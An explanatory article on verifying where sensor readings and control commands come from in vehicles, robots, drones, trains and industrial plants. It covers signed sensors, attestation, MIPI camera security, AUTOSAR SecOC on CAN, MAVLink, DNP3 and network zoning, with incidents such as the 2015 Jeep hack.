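A program that limits a car's speed based on its stopping distance needs readings from the car's own sensors. In the DejaVu attack, an impersonator on the vehicle's internal network can resend old lidar scans because the receiving software cannot identify the device that sent them. Provenance is the missing evidence of which device produced a measurement, when and in what state it did so, and what happened to the data afterwards.

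The idea goes back to a 2010 proposal by two Microsoft researchers, Stefan Saroiu and Alec Wolman. They were thinking of phones, whose owners can gain from faking a location or altering a photo. Their patent application, *Trusted Sensors* (2011), describes two designs. In one, the phone's security chip and an isolated program sign the readings. In the other, the sensor signs its own readings. The second design is more secure because software on the phone never handles an unsigned reading, but it requires new sensor hardware.

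### The record for one frame

Suppose a car's front camera has just captured frame 48,211. A complete provenance record would contain the following:

| Item | For this frame | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity | The camera's serial number, backed by its key | Another device sending frames in its place |
| Firmware state | A hash of the program running in the camera | Altered or outdated software |
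| Settings | Exposure, gain, test pattern off | A genuine camera in a test mode |
| Calibration version | A hash of the calibration file | Mounting angles left over from an earlier camera |
| Time of capture | 14:05:12.367 | An old frame presented as new |
| Sequence number | 48,211 | Missing, repeated or reordered frames |
| Transformations | Colour conversion and resizing, with the program that did each | Unrecorded changes after capture |

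A sensor's settings are easy to overlook. *Software Abstractions for Trusted Sensors* (Liu, Saroiu and colleagues, 2012) points out that some satellite receivers have a simulation mode in which they report invented positions. A signature on an invented position would still be valid, so the signature must also cover the sensor's state, including whether it is in simulation mode.

The workshop signs the calibration file once, and each record then needs only the file's hash, typically 32 bytes, for an investigator to find the exact angles in use. *The Birthmark Standard* (2026), a proposal for authenticating photos, uses the hash of a camera's factory calibration map as the camera's fingerprint. But anyone with a copy of the map can compute the same hash, and recalibration changes it. The proposal also includes a private key that never leaves the chip, which is a better basis for identity.

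Transformations are the hardest part of a measurement's history to record, because even cropping an image harmlessly invalidates the original signature. Liu, Saroiu and colleagues suggest that the processing program run where malware cannot alter it and check the sensor's signature before changing the data. If the program then signs its output together with its own identity, a reader can trace the output back to the sensor.

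### From the factory to the first frame

The main camera of Apple's iPhone 18 Pro signs pixel data at the moment of capture, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026). *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) explains that the sensor generates its own key pair during manufacture and, according to Apple, never releases the private key. Apple then certifies the public key by signing a statement that links it to that sensor. A separate security chip in the phone has its own key, and another signed document records which sensor and security chip belong together.

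A research camera in *Trustworthy and Privacy-Aware Sensing for Internet of Things* (2018) derives its keys at each power-up from tiny manufacturing differences between its circuits, so it does not have to store them while it is off.

The protected component that holds the keys is the root of trust. During a measured start-up, it computes a hash of the first program before running it, that program does the same for the next, and so on. The root of trust combines the hashes into one running value M:

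M_new = Hash(M_old ‖ Hash(program))

The symbol ‖ means the two values are joined end to end. The final M depends on every program and the order in which they start, and a malicious program that starts later cannot set M back to the expected value. Measured start-up only records which programs ran, while secure boot, which the research camera uses, blocks any program that fails its check.

The car's computer then requests an attestation, a signed statement of what software the camera is running. It sends the camera a new random number, and the camera signs that number together with M. The computer checks the signature against the camera's certificate and compares M with a list of approved values. An attacker can't replay an earlier answer because it would contain the wrong random number.

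Attestation identifies the software but does not show that the software behaves well. Husain and Nguyen demonstrated this with two image-processing programs on their own test servers. Both passed the same attestation checks and returned identical pictures for 27 photographs, but one secretly kept about 48 kilobytes per photograph, enough to reconstruct a small version of the picture. Attestation does not rule out faults either. If the Pendleton drones had attested their software, they would have correctly reported the approved update that made them fall.

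Next, the camera and the computer agree on a session key, a temporary secret for this start-up. Each sends the other a public value computed from a random secret, then combines its own secret with the value it receives. This gives both the same key, which an eavesdropper cannot compute. The camera signs its part of the exchange so that nobody can impersonate it. The key changes at every start-up, so frames from an earlier session fail the tag check and the frame counter can safely restart at zero.

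From then on, the camera adds a tag to its frames:

t = MAC(K, n ‖ time ‖ settings ‖ image)

K is the session key and n is the sequence number. The frame doesn't have to repeat the identity and firmware state, because the computer checked them before it agreed on K. The calibration hash can stay in the computer's log for the same reason, as long as the calibration file doesn't change during the session. Only the computer can treat the MAC as proof of the frame's origin. It also holds K and could have generated the MAC itself, so outside investigators need signatures or a tamper-evident log.

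### Standards for components and camera links

DMTF, an industry body for computer hardware management, publishes the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), which standardises the messages devices use at start-up to exchange certificates, attest software and agree on session keys. DMTF released version 1.4.0 of its *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* in May 2025 and updated the older 1.3 line again that December. In March, DMTF (2026) announced that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC had adopted the SPDM suite as ISO/IEC 25706:2026, which uses version 1.3.1 of the core specification. DMTF's free reference implementation, *libspdm*, already supports 1.4.0.

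*Updates On SPDM Specifications* (Hilland and Henning, 2025) explains that SPDM version 1.4 can manage separate certificates for each signing algorithm, including ML-DSA. This matters for machines with long lives because ML-DSA should resist future quantum computers. An ML-DSA signature at the strongest setting takes 4,627 bytes instead of 64, which is acceptable at start-up but would be wasteful on small, frequent messages.

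For the camera link itself, the MIPI Alliance, the industry group behind the widely used CSI-2 camera interface, has written four specifications. MIPI Alliance's *MIPI Camera Security Framework* describes how they fit together:

| Specification | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Camera Service Extensions (CSE) 2.0 | Tags and optional encryption for image data |
| Camera Security 1.0 | Authentication and session keys, using SPDM |
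| Camera Security Profiles 1.0 | Common choices that let different makers' products work together |
| CCISE 1.0 | Tags and optional encryption for commands to the sensor |

The protection runs from the sensor chip to the processor chip, so the bridges and cables between them need not be trustworthy. The framework also applies to radars and lidars that use CSI-2. Commands to the sensor need as much protection as the images, because an attacker who can lower the exposure can darken the images without forging any. MIPI Alliance's *MIPI CSE* lists a checksum, a frame counter and a timeout as older features for catching faults. The checksum detects accidental errors but not forgery, because anyone can compute a correct checksum for a false image.

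CCISE, released in December 2025, is the newest of the four. MIPI Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security* announced version 1.1 of Camera Security and its profiles for mid-2026, with an option that halves the number of handshake operations before secure video can start. Only members can access the specifications, which makes it harder for outside researchers to check them for mistakes.

Carmakers can buy authenticated cameras. *CMOS image sensor supports MIPI CSE 2.0 cybersecurity standard* (Traiger, 2025) reports on the OX08D20, an 8-megapixel sensor that OmniVision announced for driver assistance and autonomous driving. Embedded Computing Design's *Understanding the Need for Cyber-Secure Image Sensors in ADAS and In-Cabin Monitoring* (onsemi, 2023) reports that onsemi has built security features into selected driver-assistance sensors since 2018, including certificates, pre-shared keys,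 and MACs on the video and on important settings. These announcements don't show how many cars on the road use such sensors.

### The cost of authenticating video

An 8-megapixel camera with 12 bits per pixel and 30 frames a second produces

8,000,000 × 12 × 30 = 2.88 billion bits per second

or 360 megabytes per second. Software signatures have trouble keeping up. On the ARM development board that Liu, Saroiu and colleagues used, signing one 48-byte satellite reading took 46 milliseconds, while a new camera frame arrives every 33. A better implementation on the same board was more than four times as fast. Signing takes the same time however large the image is, because the program signs only a hash, but it has to compute that hash over the whole image.

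A MAC avoids the slow signature but still has to process every protected byte. The MIPI specifications base the MAC on AES, a standard cipher that works on 16-byte blocks, so the camera must process 22.5 million blocks a second. A simple AES circuit takes about ten clock cycles per block and would have to run continuously at 225 megahertz, so sensor makers put the calculation in dedicated hardware.

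MIPI offers two sets of algorithms. AES-CMAC suits sensors with little spare circuitry, but it processes blocks in sequence because each step depends on the previous result. AES-GMAC can process several blocks at once. It comes with optional encryption and suits sensors with dedicated hardware for it.

The designer can also choose how often to send a tag. One 16-byte tag per frame adds almost nothing to the data, but the computer can't verify the top of the image until the bottom has arrived. If the camera takes the full 33 milliseconds to send the frame, a car at 20 metres per second moves about 0.7 metres in that time. With a tag on each of 2,160 image lines, the computer can check each line as it arrives, and the tags increase the data rate by about 8.3 million bits a second, or 0.3%.

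Protecting only part of each frame reduces computation, power use and heat. MIPI lets the designer change the protected part from one frame to the next. If the camera protects a quarter of the image, the MAC processes 0.72 billion bits a second instead of 2.88 billion. But an attacker who knows which part is unprotected can erase a pedestrian there without invalidating the tag. Partial protection is easier to justify for a parking display than for a camera used for automatic braking.

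Published measurements of the finished hardware are scarce. In *Securing Camera Data*, Neustadter and Kalra (2026) present a Synopsys circuit design that they say protects the stream without compromising bandwidth or latency. They give no latency or power figures, so an engineer would have to measure both before relying on the claim.

### Content credentials for published pictures

News organisations face a related problem, since readers want to know where a picture came from and who edited it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has a standard for this, called content credentials. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record to the file, with a hash that ties the record to the picture. Each later program can add a record of its own edits that refers to the earlier version.

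Content credentials cover the last row of the provenance table better than MIPI's camera-link protection, which ends when the frame reaches the processor. But they do not meet a control loop's most important needs. They apply to finished files, which a reader may check days later, while a car has to accept or reject a frame within milliseconds. A genuine picture from last year still has valid credentials, so they do not stop an attacker from replaying it into a live system. They also do not detect missing pictures or protect the commands that configure the sensor.

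The two approaches can work in sequence. *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025) proposes authenticating the link from the sensor, processing the image in an isolated part of the processor, and outputting the result as a C2PA file. A car could use this sequence for video clips that leave the vehicle as evidence, and use MACs alone for the live stream.

### A genuine camera and a false scene

A tag protects data only after the sensor has computed the tag. If a laser, radio interference or a hardware trojan falsifies the reading before then, the sensor authenticates the false reading. Liu, Saroiu and colleagues exclude such attacks from those their system is meant to stop, and give the example of someone holding a lighter next to a temperature sensor.

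Sony adds depth information to its signed pictures to show that the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject, according to Digital Camera World's *Thank you, Sony! Camera Verify combats fake photos with 3D image authentication*. This can expose a photograph of a screen. It would not help a car much, because a dummy pedestrian has depth and a misleading road sign is flat like a genuine one.

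Authentication still makes attacks harder. An attacker on the vehicle's network who lacks the keys can no longer forge frames and must instead put light, sound or objects in front of each sensor. Authentication also helps engineers tell a faulty sensor from a faulty link. If a reading has a valid tag but disagrees with the motion model, the link is an unlikely cause, so they can focus on the sensor, its calibration, the scene and the model.

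### Stolen keys

Someone who extracts a camera's private key can imitate that camera with any device. Each camera needs its own key, because if every camera of a model shared one, extracting it from a single camera would let an attacker imitate them all. The manufacturer's signing key is even more valuable to a thief, who could use it to certify any number of fake sensors. Storing a key in a security chip does not guarantee that it can't be stolen. Liu, Saroiu and colleagues note that the specification for the chips they used did not require protection against physical tampering.

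If a sensor's signing key is stolen, the remedy is to revoke its certificate, but a car that has been parked underground for a month will not have the latest list of revoked certificates. The thief can also backdate new forgeries, which makes old recordings suspect. 9to5Mac reports that Apple may revoke earlier authentications from a sensor it considers compromised, in which case genuine photographs lose their authenticated status along with the forgeries. A time stamp from an independent service can preserve the status of some genuine photographs by proving that they were signed before the theft, but only if the date of the theft is known.

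### Replacement parts and repair

Keys that tie a sensor to one machine also affect repairs. *apple platform security guide*, abbypan's (2020) notes on Apple's security guide, describes a fingerprint sensor that receives a key at the factory, shared only with the security chip in the same device. A replacement sensor from another phone has the wrong key, even if it is genuine and works.

Suppose an independent workshop replaces a car's broken front camera with a working one from a scrapped car and calibrates it. The car still rejects the replacement's frames until someone registers its key. If only the manufacturer can register keys, it decides who may repair the car and at what price. Once it stops supporting the model, owners can no longer replace a broken camera. Critics of paired parts therefore see them as a restriction on independent repair, whatever their security value.

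Manufacturers can argue that a camera of unknown origin is dangerous in a self-driving car, and MIPI Alliance lists illegitimate, substandard components among the threats its framework addresses. But verifying a sensor's identity doesn't prove its quality. The repaired sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 could have passed an identity check and still been 21 degrees out.

For security, someone must authorise the new sensor, but it does not have to be the manufacturer. The owner could approve the replacement, and the workshop could register the camera's key, calibrate the camera against a target and sign the new calibration file. An independent body could certify cameras from other makers. A dishonest workshop could abuse this procedure, but requiring physical access to the car would limit the harm to one vehicle at a time, and the workshop's signature would identify who did the work. The car could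 show a human driver the picture from an uncertified camera but not use that camera for autonomous driving.

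## Authenticating commands

Authenticating camera images does little to protect a car if any device on its internal network can send commands to the brakes. This is possible in many cars because their controllers communicate over the CAN bus. Bosch released CAN in 1986, when cars had no connection to the outside world, to replace the separate wires between controllers with one shared pair.

### What a CAN message contains

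A classic CAN message consists mainly of an identifier and up to 64 bits of data. In *SoK: Kicking CAN Down the Road*, Serag, Tang and colleagues (2025) explain how the identifier sets the message's priority. If two controllers start sending at the same moment, each transmits its identifier bit by bit while reading the wires. A 0 overrides a 1, so a controller that sends a 1 but reads a 0 stops and waits. With identifiers shortened to three bits, 5 (101) beats 6 (110) at the second bit, and its message continues without delay.

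The identifier also indicates what the data mean, such as wheel speed, but it does not identify the sender. Manufacturers normally assign each identifier to one controller, but the standard does not enforce this. *Robust Multicast Origin Authentication in MACsec and CANsec for Automotive Scenarios* (Cena, Seno and Scanzio, 2025) reports that thieves have exploited this by connecting devices to cars' wiring and sending messages that unlock the doors and start the engine. An intruder may not need physical access to the car, since researchers have also reached the bus wirelessly, as in the 2015 Jeep attack.

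### SecOC, step by step

Carmakers can add authentication without replacing the bus. AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that standardises vehicle software, has a method for this called Secure Onboard Communication (SecOC). In the version that AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024) calls Profile 1, the sender and receiver share a secret key K, each keeps a counter, and the sender computes the tag

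t = first 24 bits of MAC(K, message number ‖ data ‖ full counter)

The MAC uses the AES cipher. Its input includes the message number, which prevents an attacker from reusing a valid MAC on a different kind of message. The complete MAC has 128 bits, twice as many as a classic CAN message can hold, so SecOC shortens it to 24 bits. SecOC also sends only the lowest 8 bits of the counter, which leaves 32 bits for data.

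Suppose message 1,001 orders the brakes to apply 30% of their force. The lowest 8 bits of the counter are the remainder after dividing it by 256, here 233. The sender transmits the order, the number 233 and the tag. The receiver, which last accepted message 1,000, then does the following:

1. It rebuilds the full counter. Its stored value is 1,000 = 3 × 256 + 232. Since 233 is greater than 232, it keeps the 3 and gets 3 × 256 + 233 = 1,001.
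2. It computes the tag from the message number, the data and the rebuilt counter, using its own copy of the key.
3. It compares the two tags. If they match, it passes the order to the brake software and stores 1,001. If not, it can try the next possible counter value, and it discards the message after a set number of attempts.

When the received remainder is not greater than the stored one, the receiver assumes that the counter has passed a multiple of 256. The receiver can therefore miss up to 255 messages in a row and still rebuild the right value. The same rule stops replay. If someone resends message 1,001 after the receiver has accepted message 1,005, the remainder 233 is lower than the stored 237. The receiver rebuilds the counter as 1,257, so the old tag does not match.

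### How much protection 24 bits give

A random guess at a 24-bit tag is correct about once in 16.8 million tries. An attacker who can make 1,000 tries a second without being cut off will succeed after 4.7 hours on average. AUTOSAR notes that NIST, the US standards institute, considers tags of 64 bits or more sufficient against guessing, and it leaves a security expert to decide whether to use shorter ones.

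| Format | Counter bits sent | MAC bits sent | Average time to guess a tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecOC Profile 1 | 8 | 24 | 4.7 hours |
| SecOC Profile 2 | None | 24 | 4.7 hours |
| SecOC Profile 3, for CAN | 4 | 28 | 3.1 days |
| A 64-bit tag | Any | 64 | 585 million years |

Profile 2 uses no counter at all, so it does not stop replay. AUTOSAR permits it only where the controllers have no synchronised counter.

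AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication* (2024) shows that the count of attempts in step 3 restarts with each message, so the limit does not slow down guessing. Extra attempts help the attacker, because a forged tag passes if it is valid for any of the counter values tried. With four values per message, the average time to guess a valid tag falls to about 1.2 hours.

A short tag is still useful. A correct guess gets only one false message through, and if that message contains a wheel speed, a genuine one may correct it a hundredth of a second later. A thousand guesses a second would use about a quarter of the capacity of a typical 500-kilobit-per-second CAN bus, and a monitor could easily notice so many failures. Guessing is more dangerous when a single command has a lasting effect, such as unlocking the doors of a car parked overnight. Such commands need longer tags and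 a limit on failures over time. The limit must not shut out the genuine sender, or an attacker could block its commands by sending bad ones.

### Counters after a restart

A receiver has to keep its counter through a restart, but permanent memory wears out if a controller writes to it a hundred times a second. AUTOSAR's solution divides the counter into three parts. The trip counter rises each time the car starts and is the only part that has to survive a loss of power. The reset counter rises at regular intervals, and the message counter rises with each message.

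One controller acts as the master. At start-up and at regular intervals afterwards, it broadcasts the current trip and reset counters in an authenticated message. The other controllers check the message's tag and adopt the new values. Commands replayed from an earlier trip then fail because their tags were computed with an older trip counter. A 24-bit trip counter would last about 2,300 years at 20 starts a day.

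A controller that restarts by itself while the car is moving cannot verify commands until it receives the next synchronisation message, which can take up to a second if the master sends one every second. The problem is worse if the controller cannot read its stored trip counter, because it then starts again from the initial value. Until a genuine synchronisation message arrives, it might accept one recorded on an earlier trip, along with the commands recorded on that trip. AUTOSAR therefore recommends storing the trip counter securely.

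### When a whole group holds the key

Several controllers often need the same message. In an example from Cena and colleagues, wheel speed goes to the anti-lock brakes, the speedometer and sometimes the stereo, which turns up the volume as the car goes faster. If these controllers share one MAC key, any of them can create valid tags. A stereo infected by a fake download could then send false wheel speeds to the brakes. The real sender might notice the impostor but could not prove which messages were genuine.

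Separate keys for each pair of controllers would prevent this, but the wheel-speed message would then need three 24-bit tags. These total 72 bits, and a classic CAN message can hold only 64. A network of 20 controllers would also need 190 keys. A 512-bit digital signature would fill eight messages.

Serag and colleagues describe a cheaper option, in which a central monitor shares a different key with each controller. The monitor checks every message during transmission and interrupts a forged one with an error signal, so that the receivers discard it. Controllers need no key to receive messages, and because each key is different, the stereo cannot imitate the wheel-speed sensor. However, if the monitor breaks down, forged messages get through, and an intruder who takes it over can block any message.

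### An origin check for Ethernet and CAN XL

Newer vehicle networks have more room for authentication. MACsec protects Ethernet, and CANsec is a planned counterpart for CAN XL, the latest generation of CAN. Both use MACs and message numbers to reject forged and replayed messages from devices without the key. They still have the group-key problem, so Cena and colleagues designed an add-on that identifies the sender.

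The scheme uses a chain of hashed keys like Galileo's. Each message contains the next key, which the stereo cannot work out from the earlier ones. If the last genuine message contained K₅, the receiver hashes the key in the new message and checks that the result is K₅. If the receiver misses three messages and the next one contains K₉, it hashes that key four times to get K₅. Unlike Galileo, the scheme includes the key in the message itself, so the receiver can act on a command immediately.

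This is safe only if all receivers get the message at the same time. A compromised switch with the group key could delay a message, change its contents and pass it on with the correct chain key. Cena and colleagues therefore assume a shared bus, or switches that a remote attacker cannot reprogram. Even a shared bus may not be enough. Serag and colleagues describe an attack on CAN in which a device overwrites the end of a message in transit while leaving an authentication token at the start intact.

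A chain eventually runs out of keys, so its last message introduces the next chain. A receiver that missed that message would reject every later message, even genuine ones, until the sender set up the receiver again. To prevent this, the add-on runs two overlapping chains and accepts a message that fits either one.

In one example, a controller sends a message every 10 milliseconds and uses chains of 1,023 keys plus a starting value. Storing them takes at least 32 kilobytes of memory. Receivers can miss up to 511 messages in a row, about five seconds' worth, without having to be set up again. An attacker has at most 0.31 seconds to work out a key before the sender reveals it. These figures come from calculations, not tests on vehicle hardware. The keys are 16 bytes long, so they would not fit into a classic CAN message.

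### What a new bus would fix

Serag and colleagues reviewed 150 papers on CAN security published up to June 2025. Of the 107 that propose defences, 88 mainly protect integrity and only five mainly protect availability, the ability of messages to get through. They found effective defences against seven of ten kinds of integrity attack, but none against attacks that stop communication by interfering with the bus rules, such as flooding the bus with high-priority messages. Message authentication does not stop these attacks, because an attacker can block a brake command without forging anything.

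These counts describe the research, not the cars on the road. The review left out papers that repeated an earlier idea, and it could rate a defence as effective based on analysis, without a test on a real bus.

The review also concludes that CAN is easier to secure than is commonly thought, and that none of its security gaps has a cause unique to CAN. Other shared buses have the same trouble with group keys and with excluding a device that disrupts communication. Cena and colleagues expect newer networks to prevent, or at least seriously hinder, theft through the wiring. Both views can be right, because MACsec and CANsec can keep out a thief's device without a key but cannot stop a compromised controller that already has one.

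### Commands to drones, robots and plants

Many machines also take commands over radio or the internet. MAVLink is a common format for messages between drones and their ground stations. MAVLink 2 has an optional "signature", which is really a MAC because the drone and the ground station share the key. The signature adds 13 bytes to a message, including a 48-bit time stamp and a 48-bit tag. Guessing the tag at 1,000 tries a second would take about 8,900 years on average.

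The drone rejects a message if its time stamp is not newer than the last one on the same connection. On a new connection, it rejects time stamps more than a minute behind its own clock. A drone that sets this clock from satellite signals can therefore reject a genuine operator's messages if a spoofer moves the time forward. Operators have to install the key over a secure connection such as a USB cable, because the message that sets the key contains it.

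MAVLink signing doesn't limit what the holder of the key can order. ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots, can limit which commands each program sends. Its programs exchange messages under named topics, such as camera images or movement commands. With security switched on, each program has a certificate and a signed list of the topics it may use, so the camera program can send images but cannot steer the robot. Security is off by default. Even when it is on, one mode lets programs without credentials start unprotected, which is convenient during development but dangerous in a finished robot.

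Factories and utilities have used Modbus since 1979. A Modbus command to open a valve contains the address of the valve's output and the new value, but nothing that identifies the sender, so any device that can reach the controller over the network can send it.

DNP3, a protocol common in power and water supply, has an extension called Secure Authentication. When a control centre sends a critical command, the remote station replies with a random number. The control centre computes a message authentication code (MAC) from that number and the command, and the station carries out the command only if the MAC is correct. If a radio message takes 0.3 seconds each way, the command takes effect after 0.9 seconds instead of 0.3. A faster mode uses an earlier random number and a counter, so the control centre can send the MAC with the command.

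OPC UA, a newer industrial standard, uses certificates to authenticate programs and can also check the identity and permissions of the person using them. But it can also run without message security, so equipment that supports OPC UA is not necessarily protected.

| Protocol | Check on the sender | Check for replay | Check on permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAVLink 2 with signing | Shared key | Time stamp | None |
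| ROS 2 with security on | Certificate for each program or group of programs | Message counter | Signed list of topics |
| Modbus | None | None | None |
| DNP3 Secure Authentication | Keys for each user | Random number or counter | Role of each user |
| OPC UA with security on | Certificates, often with a user login | Sequence number | Rights to each item, if configured |

### Trains that anyone could stop

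On long American freight trains, a device on the last car reports the air pressure in the brake line to the locomotive by radio. It can also receive an emergency command to release the air at the rear, which applies the brakes from both ends. In July 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published an advisory on this radio link (CVE-2025-1727). The link protects messages only with a checksum, which does not stop forgery. CISA warned that an attacker could stop a train suddenly or cause its brakes to fail.

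CISA knew of no attacks that had exploited the flaw, although the rail industry had known about it for more than a decade. The Association of American Railroads was working on replacement equipment and protocols. A software update could not easily solve the problem, because the device on the last car has to work with whatever locomotive is pulling the train.

People exploited a similar weakness in Poland. The railways' radio stop signal was a sequence of tones with no authentication, and train radios that received it applied the brakes automatically. On 25 August 2023 someone transmitted the signal near Szczecin and stopped about 20 trains. More trains stopped over the following days, and police arrested two men in Białystok. The railway company said that passengers had not been in danger.

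This openness was meant to let a driver who sees an obstacle stop every nearby train without knowing which ones they are. With authentication, every locomotive on the network, including visiting foreign ones, would need the right keys.

### One key for every robot

In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed flaws in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up Wi-Fi on several four-legged and humanoid robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. The robots encrypted this connection, but they all used the same built-in key, so anyone who extracted it from one robot could communicate with the others. To identify an authorised user, the robots checked only for a fixed piece of text. Another flaw let an attacker within Bluetooth range run programs with full control of the robot, and an infected robot could infect others nearby.

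Unitree said later that month that it had fixed most of the problems and would distribute updates. Giving each robot its own key would have limited the damage from an extracted key to one machine, but would not have fixed the flaw that let the attacker run programs.

### Why operators leave authentication off

Delay is often the weakest of the usual reasons for not authenticating commands. It matters in a control loop that runs a thousand times a second, or when every command needs an extra exchange over a slow radio link. But in a freight train two kilometres long, the drop in air pressure that applies the brakes takes about seven seconds to travel from one end to the other, so taking a few thousandths of a second to check an authentication tag would make no practical difference.

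Managing the keys is harder because someone has to install them, replace them when a part changes, and revoke them when a device is stolen or a contractor leaves. Serag and colleagues found that few CAN studies deal with removing a compromised controller from a group. If the group shares a key, every remaining member needs a new one after the removal, and a controller that misses the change will reject genuine commands.

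Old equipment delays the move to authenticated commands even when new equipment supports them. Industrial controllers often stay in use for 20 years or more, and some cannot compute a message authentication code (MAC) in time. While an operator replaces them one by one, the new devices may have to accept messages without MACs, and an attacker can send messages in that old format. The operator gets the full benefit of authentication only after disabling the old format. In the meantime, a gateway in front of an old controller can check commands, but it does not protect the wires between the gateway and the controller.

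The strongest objection to authenticating commands is that a machine might reject a genuine emergency command. Sending the command ten times helps if radio noise destroys some of the copies, but a receiver with the wrong key will reject all ten. AUTOSAR allows for such situations with an optional override that accepts messages that fail the check. A sender that cannot compute a tag can also be set up to transmit a fixed pattern instead. In the three-part counter scheme, controllers keep communicating after the message counter reaches its maximum, although they can no longer detect replay.

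An attacker could also exploit each of these exceptions, so an override should apply only to named messages, for a limited time, and leave a record. Operators can also set different rules for stopping and starting. A machine might accept a stop command from any of several keys, including an emergency key, but accept a command to restart or release the brakes only from one authorised sender. This works only if stopping is reasonably safe, as it is for most factory robots but not for a drone in flight. Regularly testing the emergency command with the keys in use would reveal a wrong key before anyone needed the command.

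### Valid commands that are still dangerous

A controller that an intruder has taken over still holds the right key, so its false messages pass authentication. Serag and colleagues describe a compromised brake controller that reports false brake values. Another device can detect them only by comparing them with the behaviour of the whole vehicle, for example by checking whether the car is slowing down.

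Genuine commands from people can be dangerous too. Mechanics need diagnostic commands that can switch off a car's functions or change its software. A mechanic's tool might have permission to disable the brakes for a repair, but even if its command is authentic, new and unaltered, the brake controller should refuse it unless the car is standing still. The controller relies on the reported wheel speed to check this. If an infected stereo can use the group key to report a speed of zero, the controller could accept the mechanic's command while the car is moving on a motorway.

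## Dividing the control network

False messages from an infected stereo can affect a car's brakes only if they reach the brakes. The brakes don't need any data from the stereo, so a device between the two could forward wheel speed to the stereo and block all messages from the stereo to the brakes.

A flat network has no internal barriers, so any device on it can send messages to any other. With 200 devices there are 200 × 199 = 39,800 possible pairs of sender and receiver, although the machines may need only a few hundred of them. An intruder who gets in through an infected email attachment on an office computer, or through a security camera that still has its factory password, can then reach the controllers of valves and motors, which often accept any correctly formatted command. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre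 (NCSC) published in January 2026 with agencies from six other countries, describes a contractor who connects to a flat network to service one machine and can reach all the others. "Operational technology" is the usual name for computers that control physical equipment.

### The Jeep demonstration

In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely interfered with a Jeep Cherokee while a *Wired* journalist drove it on a motorway near St Louis. From Miller's house they changed the radio and wiper settings, then disengaged the transmission, so the accelerator stopped working. Later, in a car park, they disabled the brakes at low speed.

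Miller and Valasek got into the car's systems through the head unit, the computer behind the dashboard screen, which had a cellular connection. A service intended for programs inside the head unit also accepted connections from the mobile network, without a password. The head unit's main processor couldn't send messages on the car's CAN buses, but a smaller chip next to it could. That chip did not check new software for a valid signature, so Miller and Valasek were able to replace its software using the main processor. They could then send messages to the controllers for the engine, brakes and steering.

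The Jeep's network separated the entertainment system from the driving controls, but the separation failed because an intruder on the entertainment side could reprogram the chip that enforced it.

Three days after *Wired* published the story, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. The mobile carrier blocked the connection in its own network, and owners received new software on a USB stick or from a dealer. These fixes closed the entry point but did not change the wiring. Starting with the 2018 model year, the company fitted a gateway that separates the head unit and the diagnostic socket from the other controllers. Independent workshops must now register their tools before they can clear fault codes through the gateway. A United Nations regulation, which the EU has applied to all new cars since July 2024, requires manufacturers to assess and manage such risks but does not prescribe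 a network layout.

### Zones and conduits

IEC 62443, a family of international standards for securing industrial control systems, describes a general method for dividing a control network into zones connected by conduits. A zone is a group of devices with the same security needs, and a conduit is a controlled connection between two zones.

The designer first groups devices into zones by the harm an intruder could do with them. A warehouse robot's safety scanner and the camera over the car park are both optical sensors, but they belong in different zones because only the scanner keeps the robot from hitting someone. The standard also advises separate zones for safety equipment, wireless devices and temporarily connected devices, such as a technician's laptop.

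The next step is to list every data flow between zones, with its sender, receiver, message type and purpose. Recording traffic for a few weeks helps, but it misses rare flows, such as those from an annual calibration, and can miss entire links. NCSC warns that an unsecured radio link may not appear on any network diagram. One example is the Bluetooth connection through which one Unitree robot could infect another. The conduits then allow only the listed flows.

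Each zone gets a target security level from 1 to 4. Level 1 protects against accidents and careless misuse, and level 2 against deliberate attackers with simple tools and ordinary skills. Level 3 protects against attackers who know control systems and have moderate resources, and level 4 against attackers with the same knowledge, large resources and strong motivation. The designer can set different levels for different properties, for example a high one for the integrity of a robot's brake commands and a low one for their secrecy. If the installed equipment falls short of the target, the owner has to add protection or accept the remaining risk in writing.

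A warehouse with 100 robots might use these four kinds of zone:

| Zone | Devices | Target level | Messages it may send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot motion, one zone per robot | Motor controllers, brakes, safety scanner | 3 | To fleet control: position, battery charge, faults |
| Fleet control | Route planner, chargers, doors | 2 | To robots: route, stop, speed limit of 0 to 2 m/s, signed updates. To exchange: copies of status data and logs |
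| Exchange | Order queue, update store, gateway for remote support | 2 | To fleet control: orders, signed updates. To office: order status |
| Office | Order system, staff computers, security cameras | 1 | To exchange: orders |

Four zones have 12 possible one-way connections, and the table allows six. Fleet control has a lower target than robot motion because each robot's own scanner still stops the robot for a person. An intruder in fleet control could therefore cause chaos and delay but should not be able to injure anyone. This holds only if nothing fleet control sends can switch the scanner off or change its settings. Updates therefore need particular care, and fleet control should not be able to update the scanner's software.

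Network engineers call the exchange zone a demilitarised zone, a buffer between the control network and everything outside it. An intruder on an office computer can't address a robot, but can still place false orders that send the robots to fetch goods nobody bought.

### What each barrier lets through

A gateway can filter messages by type, rate and value. In the warehouse, it could accept only route, stop and speed-limit messages, with at most one of each per robot per second. It could also reject a speed limit of 5 metres per second, because the table allows no more than 2. Extra stop messages would need an exemption from the rate limit, because an intruder could otherwise use up the quota and block a genuine stop message. NCSC recommends checking the structure and values of messages against a list of what is known to be good.

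Forged messages pass this filter if their types and values are permitted and they arrive at the normal rate. If an intruder takes over the route planner, a command to drive through an aisle where people are working looks like any other route. Message authentication doesn't help, because the planner holds the right key. The robot has to compare the command with something the intruder doesn't control, such as its own scanner or a stored map of closed areas. An intruder can also get around rate limits by silencing the genuine sender, so that false messages don't have to compete with real ones. Miller and Valasek did this to a controller in the Jeep in 2016, this time connected by cable.

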